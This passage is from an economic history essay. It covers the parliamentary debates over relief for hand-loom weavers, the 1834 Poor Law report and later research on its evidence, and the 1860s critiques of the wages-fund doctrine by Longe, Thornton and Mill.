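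Gillon challenged Thomson to propose £20 million for the weavers and offered to second the motion. Parliament had recently voted the same sum to compensate West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery, and £1 million for the Protestant clergy of Ireland. One speaker put the number of people who lived by weaving at 800,000. If that was right, £20 million would have come to £25 each, or about 21 months' pay at the 5s 6d a week that Maxwell quoted. Parliament was never likely to spend so much, but a tenth of the sum would have paid for about 26 emigration schemes like the one of 1827.

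None of the later speakers answered Gillon. Thomson had told the House he was willing to relieve distress if anyone could find a workable remedy, and most of his objections to a minimum wage did not apply to a grant. A grant would not have raised the cost of weaving or driven capital out of the trade, and no employer could have evaded it. Speakers could still have objected, as in 1811, that money would raise expectations and keep people in the wrong trade, but none did.

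Supporters of the bill also pointed out that Parliament already protected other people's incomes, above all through the Corn Laws, which held up the price of grain. Robinson asked how a House that had set a minimum price for food could refuse on principle to set one for labour. Maxwell complained that distillers were protected from foreign spirits, while weavers had no protection from foreign silks. A consistent free trader such as Bowring could reply that he wanted to abolish all protection, but the government could not say this because it was keeping the Corn Laws.

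Opponents disputed the remedy more than the scale of the hardship. William Clay, an exception, calculated that a weaver's family could earn about 25s a week, more than a farm labourer. Emerson Tennent, who represented Belfast, said that whole families there worked 14 to 16 hours a day for between 3s 10d and 6s. Weaving covered so many fabrics and districts that both figures may have been accurate for some families, but Clay's cannot have been typical of the people who petitioned.

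### What the opponents offered instead

Hume and Bowring wanted to repeal the Corn Laws. Bowring argued that because Britain refused foreign corn, corn was cheap abroad and foreign countries had begun to make their own cloth. Cheap food kept their wages low, he said, so they could undersell British goods, especially those that needed a lot of hand labour, and British weavers had to accept lower pay. If Britain bought foreign corn, he argued, the price of corn abroad would rise, which would raise wages there and ease the competition.

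Cheaper bread would certainly have helped a family that spent most of its income on food, but it would not have stopped the power loom. Gillon said in 1837 that even cutting the corn duty to a tenth would bring the weavers no relief. The larger difficulty was that Parliament would not repeal the Corn Laws. Hume said later that year that the landed interest was too strong in the Commons to allow it. Parliament voted for repeal in 1846, when most of the cotton hand-loom weavers had gone.

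Hume also supported lower excise duties and a property tax. Bowring suggested teaching weavers to draw and design patterns, as in France, where a weaver with taste earned more than an ordinary workman. He also proposed tribunals to settle disputes with employers and to publish the wages employers usually paid, without making those rates binding. He did not object to unions and thought they could raise wages by restricting the supply of labour. Gillon complained in 1837 that the House had refused even the publication of wage rates.

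Bowring's most practical suggestion was to move weavers into power-loom factories. Farm labourers were migrating to places that needed factory hands, and he thought weavers should have those jobs because they were "half-trained". Yet in December 1837 Charles Hindley, another MP, described weavers applying to factories without success while government agents arranged contracts for labourers from the farming districts. If Hindley was right, the state was already paying agents to find workers for the factories, and those agents were passing over the weavers who lived nearby.

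### Would the bill have helped?

The effect of a higher legal wage would have depended on what a weaver made. In the branches of the cotton trade where only low pay kept the hand loom in use, it would have led manufacturers to install power looms sooner. Maxwell himself told the House in 1835 that when dear food pushed wages up, the "inevitable effect" was that manufacturers brought in machinery and put the hand-loom weaver out of work. He meant this as an example of the weavers' misfortunes, but it was a strong argument against his own bill.

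The bill was more likely to help weavers of fancy cloth and other goods that power looms could not yet make well. If it had raised weekly pay from 5s 6d to 6s 6d for the same amount of work, as in Hume's example, weavers as a group would have gained unless orders fell by more than about 15 per cent. Orders for luxuries with no cheap substitute could quite possibly have fallen by less than that. Fielden argued in 1837 that wealthy customers bought much of the weavers' cloth and could afford to pay more for it.

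Gillon also made an argument that the opponents ignored. As piece rates fell, weavers worked longer to make up their income, and the extra cloth flooded the market and pushed rates down again. A minimum rate might have interrupted this cycle. A man who worked 15 hours a day could have woven 15 per cent less, stopping after just under 13 hours, and earned as much as before. But nothing in the debate suggests that the bill would have shared the work evenly. Employers could have kept some weavers fully occupied and left the others to depend on parish relief, as members had predicted in 1808.

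Fielden's bill would still have been difficult to enforce. The Paisley agreement seems to have worked for several years, but it was voluntary, covered one town and had lapsed as a signed agreement by 1833. According to Hansard, a member told the Commons in 1819 that ribbon manufacturers had abandoned a similar agreement one after another, and he wanted a law to hold them to it. Fielden's bill might have solved that problem for employers who wanted to pay decently but feared that rivals would undercut them. Policing thousands of cottages where people badly needed work at any wage would have been much harder.

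The bill would probably have helped some weavers of fancy goods for a few years and hurt many who made plain cotton. Parliament had good practical reasons to reject it. Those reasons did not justify refusing all other aid, and the 1835 debate dealt with only one kind of aid.

### The Royal Commission, 1837 to 1841

Maxwell tried again on 4 July 1837 and asked for a royal commission. Thomson objected that a committee had already collected two large volumes of evidence and that another inquiry would only excite false hopes. The government lost by 53 votes to 45, according to Hansard.

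In December, before any commissioner had started work, Fielden proposed a resolution that Parliament must either raise the weavers' wages by law or relieve them of taxes. He described a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester, who had 10½d a week per person for food and clothing after paying for rent, fuel, soap and candles. Mark Philips, a member for Manchester, replied that the weavers would be the first to break a minimum wage, by offering to work for less as soon as trade fell off. He blamed the slump on the American market.

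According to Hansard, Thomson denied that machinery had caused the distress and blamed it on the weavers being "too numerous". He said he believed that machinery increased the demand for labour. This was the reabsorption argument, and Thomson applied it to the trade where it had most plainly failed. Two years earlier Bowring, who was on the same side, had named the power loom as the invention that most directly affected the hand-loom weaver. The House rejected Fielden's motion by 73 votes to 11, and several members wanted to wait for the commission.

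Nassau Senior chaired the commission, and his colleagues included Hickson and the banker Samuel Jones Loyd. Nine assistant commissioners each investigated a region or trade, and the assistants' reports appeared in 1839 and 1840. Hickson wrote a separate report recommending repeal of the Corn Laws and a national education system. The final report, published in February 1841, proposed neither a minimum wage nor a grant, and mainly advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

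Hickson's evidence, which Cunningham quotes in *The Industrial Revolution*, made this advice look less simple. At a factory in Mottram, near Manchester, Hickson saw 620 power looms at work in one room. He expected to learn that such factories had almost wiped out hand weaving in cotton, but witnesses everywhere told him there were nearly as many hand looms as ever. He concluded that the power loom had created a market for its own cloth and left the demand for hand-woven cotton much as it was. Wood's figures, which show a fall of more than two-fifths between 1831 and 1839, contradict those witnesses. By both accounts, a very large number of people were still weaving by hand long after Parliament had first told them to find other work.

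One of the commission's reports said that the weaver's best friends were those who would "advise and assist him" to move to other work. Weavers had received plenty of advice since 1811, but assistance would have cost money for training, travel or food while a man looked for a job. Cunningham, writing long afterwards in *The Industrial Revolution*, thought the government was right not to interfere because hand-loom weaving was already doomed. The trade's decline was a good reason not to support it, but it also strengthened the weavers' claim to help in leaving it. The one official plan to pay for some of them to leave had ended in 1827, when Canning heard that trade was improving.

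## The Poor Law report of 1834 and what later data show

While Parliament was turning down the weavers' requests, it restricted the parish relief that many of them lived on. The Poor Law Amendment Act of August 1834 followed the report that Senior and Chadwick had written for the Royal Commission and published in March. Their argument was mainly about farm labourers in the south of England, but the Act applied to weavers too.

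### The argument against allowances

Senior and Chadwick took one of their examples from Coggeshall in Essex, where the local scale entitled a labourer with four children to 11s 6d a week. A good workman could earn 10s, and the parish gave him another 1s 6d. A poor workman earned 8s and received 3s 6d. A man whom nobody would employ received the whole 11s 6d from the parish. All three families had the same income, so a father gained no extra income by working harder or by working at all.

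According to the report, allowances created poverty in several ways:

- **Less effort.** A labourer whose income depends on the size of his family has no reason to be skilful or diligent. Farmers suffer most, because they cannot watch men scattered over the fields and can pay for little of the work by the piece.
- **Lower wages.** Employers pay less because the parish makes up the difference. Single men lose most, since they get the smallest allowances.
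- **Early marriage.** A single man on relief has a bare subsistence, "but he has only to marry, and it increases".
- **No saving.** Farmers gave work first to men whom the parish would otherwise have to support. Senior and Chadwick tell of a waggoner, William Williams, who had about £70 and two cows. He could not find work, and he expected to find none until he was a beggar.
- **A shrinking tax base.** Once the poor rate on a farm exceeds the rent it could otherwise yield, the farmer gives it up. His labourers join the unemployed, and the remaining farms have to pay more.

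Senior and Chadwick's example of the last stage was Cholesbury in Buckinghamshire. The poor rate there rose from £99 in 1816 to £150 in 1831, and was running at £367 a year in 1832, when the parish could no longer collect it. Farmers had abandoned all but sixteen acres. They admitted they knew of no other parish in this condition. Cholesbury's population had hardly changed since 1801, so extra births are unlikely to have caused its ruin.

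### Why the argument fitted weavers badly

Senior and Chadwick did not think that relief necessarily made manufacturing workers less efficient. Most of these workers were on piece rates, so an employer could insist on hard work for the part of their income that he paid. Henderson had reached a similar conclusion about Lancashire weavers.

Senior and Chadwick objected to allowances in manufacturing because the parish was subsidising some employers against others. Around Nottingham, men made stockings at home on frames they hired for a shilling a week. An employer would cut a man's pay to, say, 6s and give him a certificate of his earnings, and the parish would add 4s or 5s. Ratepayers thus provided 40 to 45 per cent of his income. At Southwell, some employers signed false certificates so that their men could claim more. Firms that paid full wages could not compete, and Senior and Chadwick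 thought that poor relief in Essex could ruin a manufacturer in Macclesfield.

This is a serious objection to topping up wages in a trade that sells to the whole country. It does not apply to a payment that a displaced weaver could keep while he looked for other work, because such a payment would not make his old employer's cloth any cheaper. But the remedy Senior and Chadwick proposed covered every able-bodied applicant, including those who had not worked less hard because of relief.

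### Less eligibility and the workhouse

The commissioners' central principle was less eligibility, under which a person on relief had to be worse off than the poorest independent labourer. In a passage that The Victorian Web reprints, they wrote that the pauper's situation must not be "really or apparently as eligible" as the labourer's. To achieve this, they wanted parishes to stop giving outdoor relief to able-bodied people and their families and to offer them a place in a workhouse instead. They expected anyone who could earn a living to refuse, so officials would not need to investigate each case.

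The poorest labourers already ate so badly that a workhouse could hardly feed people much worse, and had to deter them by confinement and monotony instead. The Act grouped parishes into unions, each with a board of guardians, and created a three-member Poor Law Commission to supervise them.

Senior and Chadwick supported their plan with examples of parishes that had ended allowances and cut their poor rates. But a lower rate shows only that fewer people received relief or that they received less. The people who lost allowances may have found work, moved away or gone hungry.

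Economists disagreed about the Poor Law. Malthus and Ricardo had wanted to abolish it gradually, and Ricardo wrote that such laws tended "to change wealth and power into misery and weakness". Senior and Chadwick kept the right to relief because they thought it wrong to let anyone starve. Mill later supported public relief, provided it remained "considerably less desirable" than supporting oneself. John Barton, whose pamphlet had anticipated Ricardo's chapter on machinery, defended assistance as a way to help people return to regular work.

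McCulloch opposed the Act. He also doubted that the commission's inquiry had been objective (Block and Somers, 2003, *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*). He held the wages-fund doctrine as firmly as anyone, so the doctrine did not oblige an economist to support the new law.

### Slumps in the industrial north

The workhouse test rests on the assumption that a man who refuses to enter has some other way to earn a living. In a cotton town during a slump, thousands lost their work at the same time. A man might refuse the workhouse because he still had furniture to pawn, even if he could not find a job. If he accepted, he had to leave his home and his loom, which made it harder to start again when orders returned. No Poor Law union could build a workhouse large enough for everyone who was out of work in a slump, and such a building would have stood half empty when trade was good.

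When the Poor Law Commission tried to set up unions in the north in 1837, it met strong resistance. The ratepayers of Bolton elected guardians who opposed the new law, and their first act was to ask the Commission to leave poor relief there as it was. Historians have attributed such resistance to humanity, economy and dislike of central control. Dryburgh (2003), in *'Individual, Illegal, and Unjust Purposes'*, adds self-interest. He studied about 2,000 applications that Bolton's relief committee considered between 1820 and 1825. In 44 per cent, the applicant wanted help with rent, and many committee members owned houses. The committee gave landlords a reliable income by paying paupers' rent out of other people's rates.

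Bolton was not generous in other respects. The average weekly payment was 2s 1d, while a survey of Lancashire weavers in 1833 put the minimum cost of living at 2s 6d a head. The commissioners' description of labourers living comfortably on the parish did not fit a town like Bolton.

The central authorities made some concessions. The Outdoor Labour Test Order of 1842 let guardians give outdoor relief to able-bodied men who did a set task, usually breaking stones or picking old rope apart. An order of 1844 prohibited outdoor relief to the able-bodied, with exceptions for sickness and sudden emergencies. According to *Outdoor Relief*, a reference article on the workhouse system, the prohibition alone applied in 396 unions and the labour test alone in 32, mostly in the industrial north. Another 81 unions were under both orders and had some choice.

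Guardians also had a financial reason to avoid the workhouse. Clark and Page (2019) note in *Welfare reform, 1834* that supporting a person there in 1842 cost 63 per cent more than supporting them at home. Boyer finds that the Poor Law was still important in helping the unemployed of industrial cities through the slumps of 1841–42 and 1847–48. Between 1841 and 1871 only 12 to 15 per cent of people on relief were in workhouses. But relief became much less generous. Adjusted for prices, spending per head in England and Wales fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841.

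### How the commissioners gathered their evidence

The commission sent questionnaires to parishes and towns, and 26 assistant commissioners visited about 3,000 places. According to the Peel Web, a history site, 10 per cent of the questionnaires were returned, from places with about a fifth of the population. The questions did not properly separate allowances for children from subsidies for low wages. This made the answers hard to use, because the two policies have different effects. A wage subsidy may lead an employer to cut pay, while a child allowance may lead a couple to have more children.

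Senior and Chadwick admitted that they judged perhaps half of the returns worthless, but said they printed them all so that nobody could accuse them of selecting the evidence. They denied choosing the extracts that the government published in advance, and said they had left the choice to the assistant commissioners. They conceded that the index to the extracts contained expressions of opinion, but blamed the people who prepared it.

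The commissioners had to choose which answers to quote in the report, and they quoted hundreds of hostile stories about allowances. They believed that errors would cancel out with so many witnesses. That works if witnesses make independent mistakes, but most of these were clergymen, parish officers and other local notables who had been hearing the same criticisms of the Poor Law for thirty years. The commission hardly ever questioned people who received relief.

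The report's best evidence was a comparison between districts. The commissioners had asked whether labourers were better or worse workmen than before. Respondents tended to say they were much the same or better where the parish managed relief strictly, and complained of idleness and insolence where allowances were common. This is more persuasive than a collection of anecdotes, but parishes often paid allowances because they had too little work in winter. Men who spent months without a proper job may have become demoralised whether or not the parish supported them.

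The dates lend some support to the charge that the conclusions came before the evidence. Few of the assistant commissioners' reports arrived before January 1833. Senior and Chadwick outlined their report at the beginning of that year's parliamentary session, when the evidence was only just going to the printer. They wrote that they then had only to add references and any qualifications the evidence might require. Yet they also wrote that nobody could make full use of so much material in manuscript.

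The commissioners had some evidence when they wrote the outline of their report, because they had already received many questionnaires. But Malthus had published the main conclusions in 1798, before anyone could have observed the effects of decades of allowances. The commissioners seem to have been looking for support for a view they already held. The historian R. H. Tawney later called their report "wildly unhistorical".

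### Blaug and Boyer

For more than a century most historians accepted the report, including many who disliked the new law. The economist Mark Blaug challenged this consensus in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), which compared the counties known for allowances with the rest. He argued that relief was too small to have much effect on how people worked, and that it went mostly to the old and infirm. He also argued that relief was a response to low wages and a shortage of rural work, not their cause.

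In his second article, *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (1964), Blaug went back to the commission's own returns. Only 0.2 per cent of parishes paid allowances for a couple's first two children. A labourer who married at twenty-five would therefore have waited years for his first child allowance, which makes the commissioners' claim about early marriage look exaggerated. Blaug called the old system "a welfare state in miniature" and thought it probably helped the economy grow. In *The Mythology of the Old Poor Law*, Taylor (1969) agreed that Blaug had exposed the weakness of the commission's evidence but warned against accepting his whole case.

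Later research supports Blaug on two points. Daniel Baugh's figures for more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, which Block and Somers reproduce, show that relief rose with the price of wheat and fell as soon as the price fell, both in parishes that used a bread scale and in those that did not. This contradicts the commissioners' belief that allowances encouraged ever larger claims.

Farm output did not collapse either. By one estimate, wheat production more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in agriculture rose by about 8 per cent. Part of the increase came from ploughing more land, and the economic historian Gregory Clark thinks output per worker rose slightly at most. But even his figures do not show the general decline that the commissioners' evidence about idle labourers would lead one to expect.

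Boyer asked why parishes had adopted outdoor relief. In *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England* (1986), he used parish data to estimate three equations together, for relief spending per head, labourers' yearly income and unemployment. Because each can affect the others, a simple comparison of relief with wages would be misleading. Spending was related to the crops a parish grew, the political power of its farmers who hired labour, its distance from London and its amount of cottage industry.

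*An Economic History of the English Poor Law, 1750–1850* (1990) concludes that outdoor relief was a rational policy for the farmers who controlled parish government. A grain farmer could have paid his men all year, or paid them enough in summer to last the winter, but it was cheaper to lay them off and let the parish support them. Suppose he laid a man off for twelve weeks and the parish paid the man 8s a week, or £4 16s in all. If farmers who hired labour paid three-quarters of the poor rate, shopkeepers, tithe-owners and small family farmers would have paid the remaining £1 4s.

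Senior and Chadwick had noticed this too. They reported that farmers liked allowances, and that a tenant could use a high poor rate, but not a high wage bill, to bargain for a lower rent. Unlike Boyer, they expected the policy to ruin the farmers eventually, because it would spoil the workforce.

### What happened to rents after 1834

Clark and Page used the Act to test the commissioners' claim, and set out their calculations in an earlier draft from 2008. Parishes that had spent more than £0.60 a head before the reform cut their average spending from £1.07 to £0.68, while parishes below that level hardly changed theirs. If allowances had done as much damage as the commissioners thought, farmland in the first group should have become much more valuable, because landlords would have gained from better workers and more investment as well as from the lower poor rate.

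| View of the old system | Expected change in rent for each £1 cut from the poor rate |
|---|---|
| It damaged effort and investment (the commissioners) | A rise of more than £1 |
| It moved money from landowners to the poor (Blaug) | A rise of £1 |
| It replaced wages that farmers would otherwise have paid (Boyer) | A fall |

Clark and Page compared rents before 1834 with tax valuations of 1842 in 2,207 rural parishes. Parishes near a growing town might have cut relief because jobs were plentiful, and their rents would have risen anyway. To separate these effects, Clark and Page predicted each parish's cut from its spending before the Act and used that prediction in place of the actual cut. They also allowed for population density, the share of farm workers, the enclosure of common land and differences between counties. By their estimate, each £1 cut from the poor rate raised rents by only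 about £0.25. They think farmers had to pay higher wages to make up for most of the lost relief.

The estimate is less secure than they suggest because it depends on the controls. Its margin of error runs from a fall of £0.39 to a rise of £0.89, which excludes the commissioners' view. Without the controls, the estimate is £1.04, with a range from £0.48 to £1.60, which is consistent with substantial damage. The controls are reasonable, particularly since the early rents come from a few plots in each parish and are a poor guide to the whole.

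They also tested the claim that relief kept surplus labourers in the countryside. Across 6,948 parishes, a cut in relief worth about 5 per cent of wages, roughly twice the average cut, reduced the population by less than 1 per cent between 1831 and 1841. In the published version they conclude that there is no evidence of any of the harms the economists had alleged, and that political economy was "born in sin".

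Their figures also raise a difficulty for Boyer's explanation. The most urban parishes of the south-east spent £0.78 a head on relief, compared with £0.25 in those of the north. Grain farmers cannot explain a difference between towns, so local custom must have mattered as well.

The estimates in *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* point to more deaths among young children and a fall of 2 to 4 per cent in rural life expectancy. This could have happened even if wages rose to replace the lost relief. Farmers would have paid the higher wage to single men and fathers of six alike, whereas much of the old relief went to large families. Those families could have lost a great deal while average income stayed the same. Crime also rose sharply in the counties with the largest cuts, according to research by Eric Melander and Martina Miotto described in the University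 of Warwick's *The impact of welfare reforms* (2025).

### Where the commissioners were right

The poor incentives that the commissioners described were real in some parishes. Clark and Page found that in 81 of 261 rural parishes, the guaranteed income for a family with three young children at least matched a farm labourer's wage outside the harvest. At Stradbroke in Suffolk, such a family was entitled to 12s 3d a week when the wage was 8s, so a father there would have kept nothing from a small rise in pay. Boyer's study of births also supports the commissioners, at least on the direction of the effect.

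The 1834 report was probably right about some forms of parish work too. Farmers complained that men sent by the parish did little work and could not be dismissed, because the parish would only send others like them. Block and Somers accept that there may be some truth in this, but they attribute it to the kind of work that officials invent for the unemployed and doubt that it affected men in ordinary jobs.

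Relief gave some fathers poor incentives, but this does not show that it made labourers poorer as a group. Overseers in a small parish knew who was hiring and could refuse relief to a man who turned work down. A winter payment to someone with no work to refuse would have had little effect on his effort. The commissioners needed to show that relief did more harm than good, and the later data give little sign that it did.

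### Futility, perversity and contrary evidence

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished three common objections to reform: that a policy will leave a problem as it was (futility), make it worse (perversity) or endanger something already achieved (jeopardy). The strict wages-fund doctrine leads to a futility argument, because under it relief only moves money from one worker to another. The report of 1834 is mostly a perversity argument.

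The claims that relief is futile and that it is perverse are hard to reconcile. If a fixed fund prevents relief from raising average wages, it should also prevent relief from lowering them, unless relief shrinks the fund or adds to the number of workers. The claims also require different evidence. To establish futility, one has to show that workers as a whole were no better off, and to establish perversity, that relief made them worse off. Someone who switches between the two claims can treat almost any continuing poverty as support for one or the other.

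High relief spending and high poverty occur together whichever causes the other, so the commissioners could read every parish with high relief spending as evidence that relief caused poverty. If a parish paid allowances and still had good workmen, they could say that the harm had not yet appeared. Senior and Chadwick wrote that "these evils are gradually evolved", and that a farmer might profit from allowances until a new generation had grown up idle.

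Senior and Chadwick interpreted changes in the poor rate in a similar way. A Commons committee had warned in 1817 that, without an effective check, the rate would probably keep rising until it absorbed the profits of land. Parliament tightened the rules in 1819, and the rate fell for six years. Senior and Chadwick credited the new rules, and treated the later increase as a return to the system's natural tendency to grow. They may have been right about the rules, but wheat prices also fell heavily in those years, and Baugh's figures suggest that cheaper wheat alone would have reduced spending.

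Block and Somers trace this resistance to evidence back to Malthus, who presented the harm done by relief as the effect of a hidden natural law. Ricardo wrote that the law of gravitation was no more certain than this one. Someone who believed in such a law could attribute any parish's success to some special circumstance rather than doubt the law.

Block and Somers also trace the argument in American politics. When President Nixon's staff were considering a guaranteed income for poor families, one adviser circulated extracts about Speenhamland, and Nixon had his officials check the history. In 1984 Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* that welfare had weakened work and marriage among the American poor. Block and Somers think such arguments helped to pass the 1996 law that ended poor families' entitlement to federal assistance.

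The comparison shows how easily people carried the argument into very different conditions, but it does not mean the American critics were wrong, since American welfare had its own rules and researchers could measure its effects directly. Marx, Engels and the economic historian Karl Polanyi, none of them conservatives, also accepted that allowances had driven wages down, although they blamed employers.

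### Theory and ratepayers' interest

Landowners had a strong financial reason to want the Act. Tenants paid the poor rate but recovered much of it through lower rents. A landlord who did not occupy property in the parish had no vote in the vestry, the meeting of ratepayers that controlled relief, so his tenants could be generous partly at his expense. The Act gave local magistrates seats on the new boards of guardians and gave large landowners extra votes in electing the other members. Boyer thinks spending fell partly because farmers who hired labour lost power.

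But landowners had the same interest in 1817, when spending on relief was near its peak and Malthus's influence on this subject was probably at its height. Parliamentary committees called for abolition, but Parliament did not act, partly because members feared unrest. Block and Somers attribute the change by 1834 to the labourers' revolt of 1830–31, the widening of the franchise in 1832 and the commissioners' decision to propose a reform that kept the right to relief. Their claim that the report also served to hide the damage Ricardo's monetary policy had done to farming is more speculative.

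Self-interest cannot explain every local decision, either. Bolton's ratepayers would have welcomed lower rates, yet they voted for guardians who opposed the Act. Officials in the Essex parish of Ardleigh introduced a bread scale in 1823, although economists had been condemning such scales for decades. They evidently gave more weight to the need to feed men who had no work than to the economists' theory.

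The cost of relief and the fear of revolt best explain why Parliament acted when it did, but economic theory did more to determine what it enacted. Ratepayers who only wanted lower local taxes could have asked for a national tax to spread the burden, or for public works in winter. The commissioners proposed the workhouse because they believed that relief itself was producing paupers. They also told landowners that pauperism had cut rents by half or more in some parishes, which gave landowners reason to expect a large gain from reform. On Clark and Page's preferred estimate, landowners recovered about a quarter of each pound that the parish stopped paying to the poor.

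## How the wages-fund doctrine was attacked and given up, 1866 to 1876

After 1834, people used the wages-fund doctrine mainly against trade unions. If employers had already fixed the total they would spend on wages, a strike could raise one group's pay only by lowering another's or by putting people out of work. This was the same as the old objection to parish relief. The doctrine's use against unions led economists to give it up, in a debate that hardly mentioned workers displaced by machines.

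### What economists already allowed unions to do

The Combination Laws of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from acting together over wages. McCulloch argued for repeal in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1824, and Vint credits his article with winning over many MPs. McCulloch wrote that if wages in a trade were below their "natural and proper" level, a union could raise them quickly, because employers would not offer a rise unprompted but could not find replacements at the low rate. If wages were already at that level, he argued, a strike for more would fail because masters could hold out longer than their men.

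Parliament repealed the laws that year, then restored some of the penalties in 1825 after a wave of strikes. McCulloch opposed anything harsher. He suggested that the government pay an economist to write a popular treatise and hawkers to sell it cheaply, rather than employ spies and soldiers.

Mill changed his mind about unions more than once. In 1848 he wrote that unions in particular trades did no lasting harm to other workers, because without them there would have been more people living on the ordinary low wage. In 1852, after engineers struck against piece-work and overtime, he replaced this passage with one in which he called unions seldom effective and seldom desirable. In 1862 he added two much friendlier paragraphs. He argued that a labourer on his own could not hold out for the market wage, or even find out what it was, so unions were "the necessary instrumentality" of a free labour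 market. But he kept his older warnings about pushing wages above the market rate.

He had been reading Fawcett and T. J. Dunning, the secretary of a London bookbinders' union. Dunning's pamphlet of 1860 shows how far the doctrine had spread. Breit quotes him comparing its propositions to two and two making four. Dunning still defended unions, arguing that employers had the stronger position in any bargain.

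### The Royal Commission on trade unions

By the 1860s some skilled trades had large, well-funded national unions. In October 1866 someone dropped a barrel of gunpowder down the chimney of a Sheffield saw grinder who had not paid his union dues. The following January, in Hornby v Close, judges refused to protect a union's money from an official who had kept it, because they regarded the union as an illegal restraint of trade. Union leaders and their opponents both asked for an inquiry, and the government appointed a Royal Commission in February 1867. That year Parliament also roughly doubled the electorate. Pastrello (2001), in *An Oversight of Marx's*, treats these events and the attack on the wages fund as one story, because popular versions of the doctrine supplied the main public argument against unions.

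Herman Merivale, a barrister who had become an under-secretary for India, put that argument to the Commission in a pure form. He said that wages could rise only if the total fund for hiring labour grew or the number of competitors for work fell, and that intelligent workmen understood this as well as anybody. James Stirling went further in an 1869 book on the Commission's evidence. He wrote that if unions took more than nature awarded, capitalists would save less, the fund would shrink, and "God's Laws" would bring wages down again.

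Breit thinks union leaders accepted the doctrine too, and cites the questioning of Robert Applegarth, who led a carpenters' union. Applegarth agreed that his members' interests depended partly on the capital in their trade and on their employers' profits. But he asked what they were supposed to do if every other trade got a rise and prices went up. These answers do not commit him to a fixed fund, since he could have believed that wages depended on profits and still expected a union to win a larger share of those profits.

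### Longe: employers hire to fill orders

Francis Longe, a London barrister, published an eighty-page pamphlet against the doctrine in 1866. He had met many employers while working for an official inquiry into child labour, and he did not believe that any of them kept a sum that had to be spent on wages. He argued that an employer decides how much labour to hire by estimating how much he can sell, and that there must be an actual or prospective purchaser before he puts his wealth into production. Economists now call the demand for labour a derived demand, because employers want labour only to produce what they expect to sell.

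Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 workers and a fund of £36,000, employers have orders that take exactly 1,000 workers to fill.

| Yearly wage | Workers that £36,000 would hire | Workers needed for the orders | Total wages if employers fill the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | 1,200 | 1,000 | £30,000 |
| £36 | 1,000 | 1,000 | £36,000 |
| £40 | 900 | 1,000 | £40,000 |

If the wage falls to £30, the wages-fund formula implies that employers will look for 1,200 workers and that their competition will push the wage back up to £36. On Longe's view, employers have no use for another 200 people, so they hire 1,000 and keep the remaining £6,000. The formula works only if employers spend the whole fund on labour. Longe compared the fund to the most that customers would pay for oysters or beef, an amount that sellers could get but are not guaranteed.

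Mill later replied on behalf of the doctrine that an employer would not leave £6,000 idle, but would invest it elsewhere or lend it to somebody who would, so it would still be spent on wages. This is a fair answer for money the employer saves, but he may spend it on carriages instead. By Mill's own reasoning about velvet, buying goods does not add to the total demand for labour.

Longe also denied that workers were a single body competing for shares of a single fund. A master shoemaker who cut his journeymen's wages did not hand the saving to a master tailor. Breit dismisses this objection because the doctrine explained only the average wage. That is true of the careful version but less true of the popular one, in which a rise for one trade came out of another's pay.

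### Thornton: more than one wage can balance supply and demand

William Thomas Thornton had worked with Mill at the East India Company, and Donoghue calls him Mill's "particular friend" in *The Early Economic Writings of William Thomas Thornton*. In *On Labour* (1869), Thornton attacked the whole theory that prices settle where supply equals demand.

Thornton's best-known example was a sale of fish on the beach at Hastings. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody accepts, say at 20 shillings. In an ordinary auction, the same buyer might get the same fish for 18 shillings if nobody else would pay that much. Supply equals demand at both prices, so something else must determine the price.

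He also observed that sellers rarely have to take whatever they can get at once. A corn dealer who sold his wheat over a season for 50 shillings a quarter might not get 20 if he had to sell each cargo as soon as it landed. Labour was the great exception, because workers usually had to sell their labour without holding any back.

In the table, employers can fill their orders and all 1,000 workers have jobs at a wage of £30, £36 or £40. If the workers would accept £30 and the employers would pay £40, supply and demand cannot determine the wage between those limits. The wage depends on which side can hold out longer, and the total spent on wages is a result of the bargaining, but the formula requires employers to settle that total before bargaining starts.

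Thornton argued that no individual employer had a fixed sum to spend on labour. Each chose how much to spend on his family, his buildings and his repairs, so he could spend more or less on labour. Thornton concluded that the country could not have a fixed fund either, since a national fund would only be the sum of the employers' funds.

Mill thought the auction examples had little practical importance. With hundreds of buyers, almost any price cut will attract another buyer. The wages example has a similar weakness, because it assumes exactly as many workers as jobs. If 1,050 people want 1,000 jobs, the 50 without work will offer to take less, and the wage will fall towards £30. A union can prevent this only if it covers nearly everyone in the trade and supports members who are out of work. Thornton's argument therefore gave most hope to skilled trades that could limit their numbers. It would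 have offered little to hand-loom weavers, who could not keep newcomers out.

### Mill: wages can come out of the employer's own spending

Mill reviewed Thornton's book in two parts, in May and June 1869, under the title *Thornton on Labour and Its Claims*. He defended supply and demand as a general theory but accepted that labour might be one of Thornton's exceptions. He gave the same reason as Longe, without mentioning him. An employer buys labour to produce goods for sale rather than to consume it, so he buys only as much as he needs to make what he thinks he can sell. A fall in wages therefore need not lead him to hire anyone else.

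Mill then asked whether a wages fund existed at all. On the old theory, an employer paid wages out of his capital and supported his household out of his profits, which he did not receive until the end of the year. Mill now called this distinction "wholly imaginary". He argued that the employer starts the year with everything he owns and draws on it for both his workers and his family, so the more he spends on one, the less he can spend on the other.

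Suppose that the employers in the example also mean to spend £8,000 on their own households, £3,000 of it on necessities. They could pay every worker £40 by cutting this spending to £4,000, or £41 by giving up everything but necessities. Few people would stay in business on such terms, so the practical limit is lower. Mill defined it as "how much would ruin him, or drive him to abandon the business". The formula assumes that nobody can add to the fund from money employers would otherwise have spent on themselves, and Mill no longer believed this.

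He concluded that economists, himself included, had been wrong to teach that unions could not raise wages, or could only make a rise come sooner. The doctrine had lost its scientific foundation and "must be thrown aside". In the second part he argued that wages could not rise so far that profits no longer compensated employers for their anxiety and risk, or fall so far that they reduced the number of workers or damaged their capacity to work. Between these limits employers and workers would have to fight over wages, and whether a union should press its claim was a question of prudence and social duty.

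In *Wages and Capital*, Taussig objects that Mill confused money with goods. If employers pay out another £4,000, workers have more money, but the country has no more bread until the next harvest. The objection is sound for a country that cannot import food and has no reserves, but by 1869 Britain had been free to buy foreign grain for more than twenty years. Taussig also concedes that the quantity of goods that reaches workers, and not only the amount of money, can vary to some extent.

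### What the review did not change

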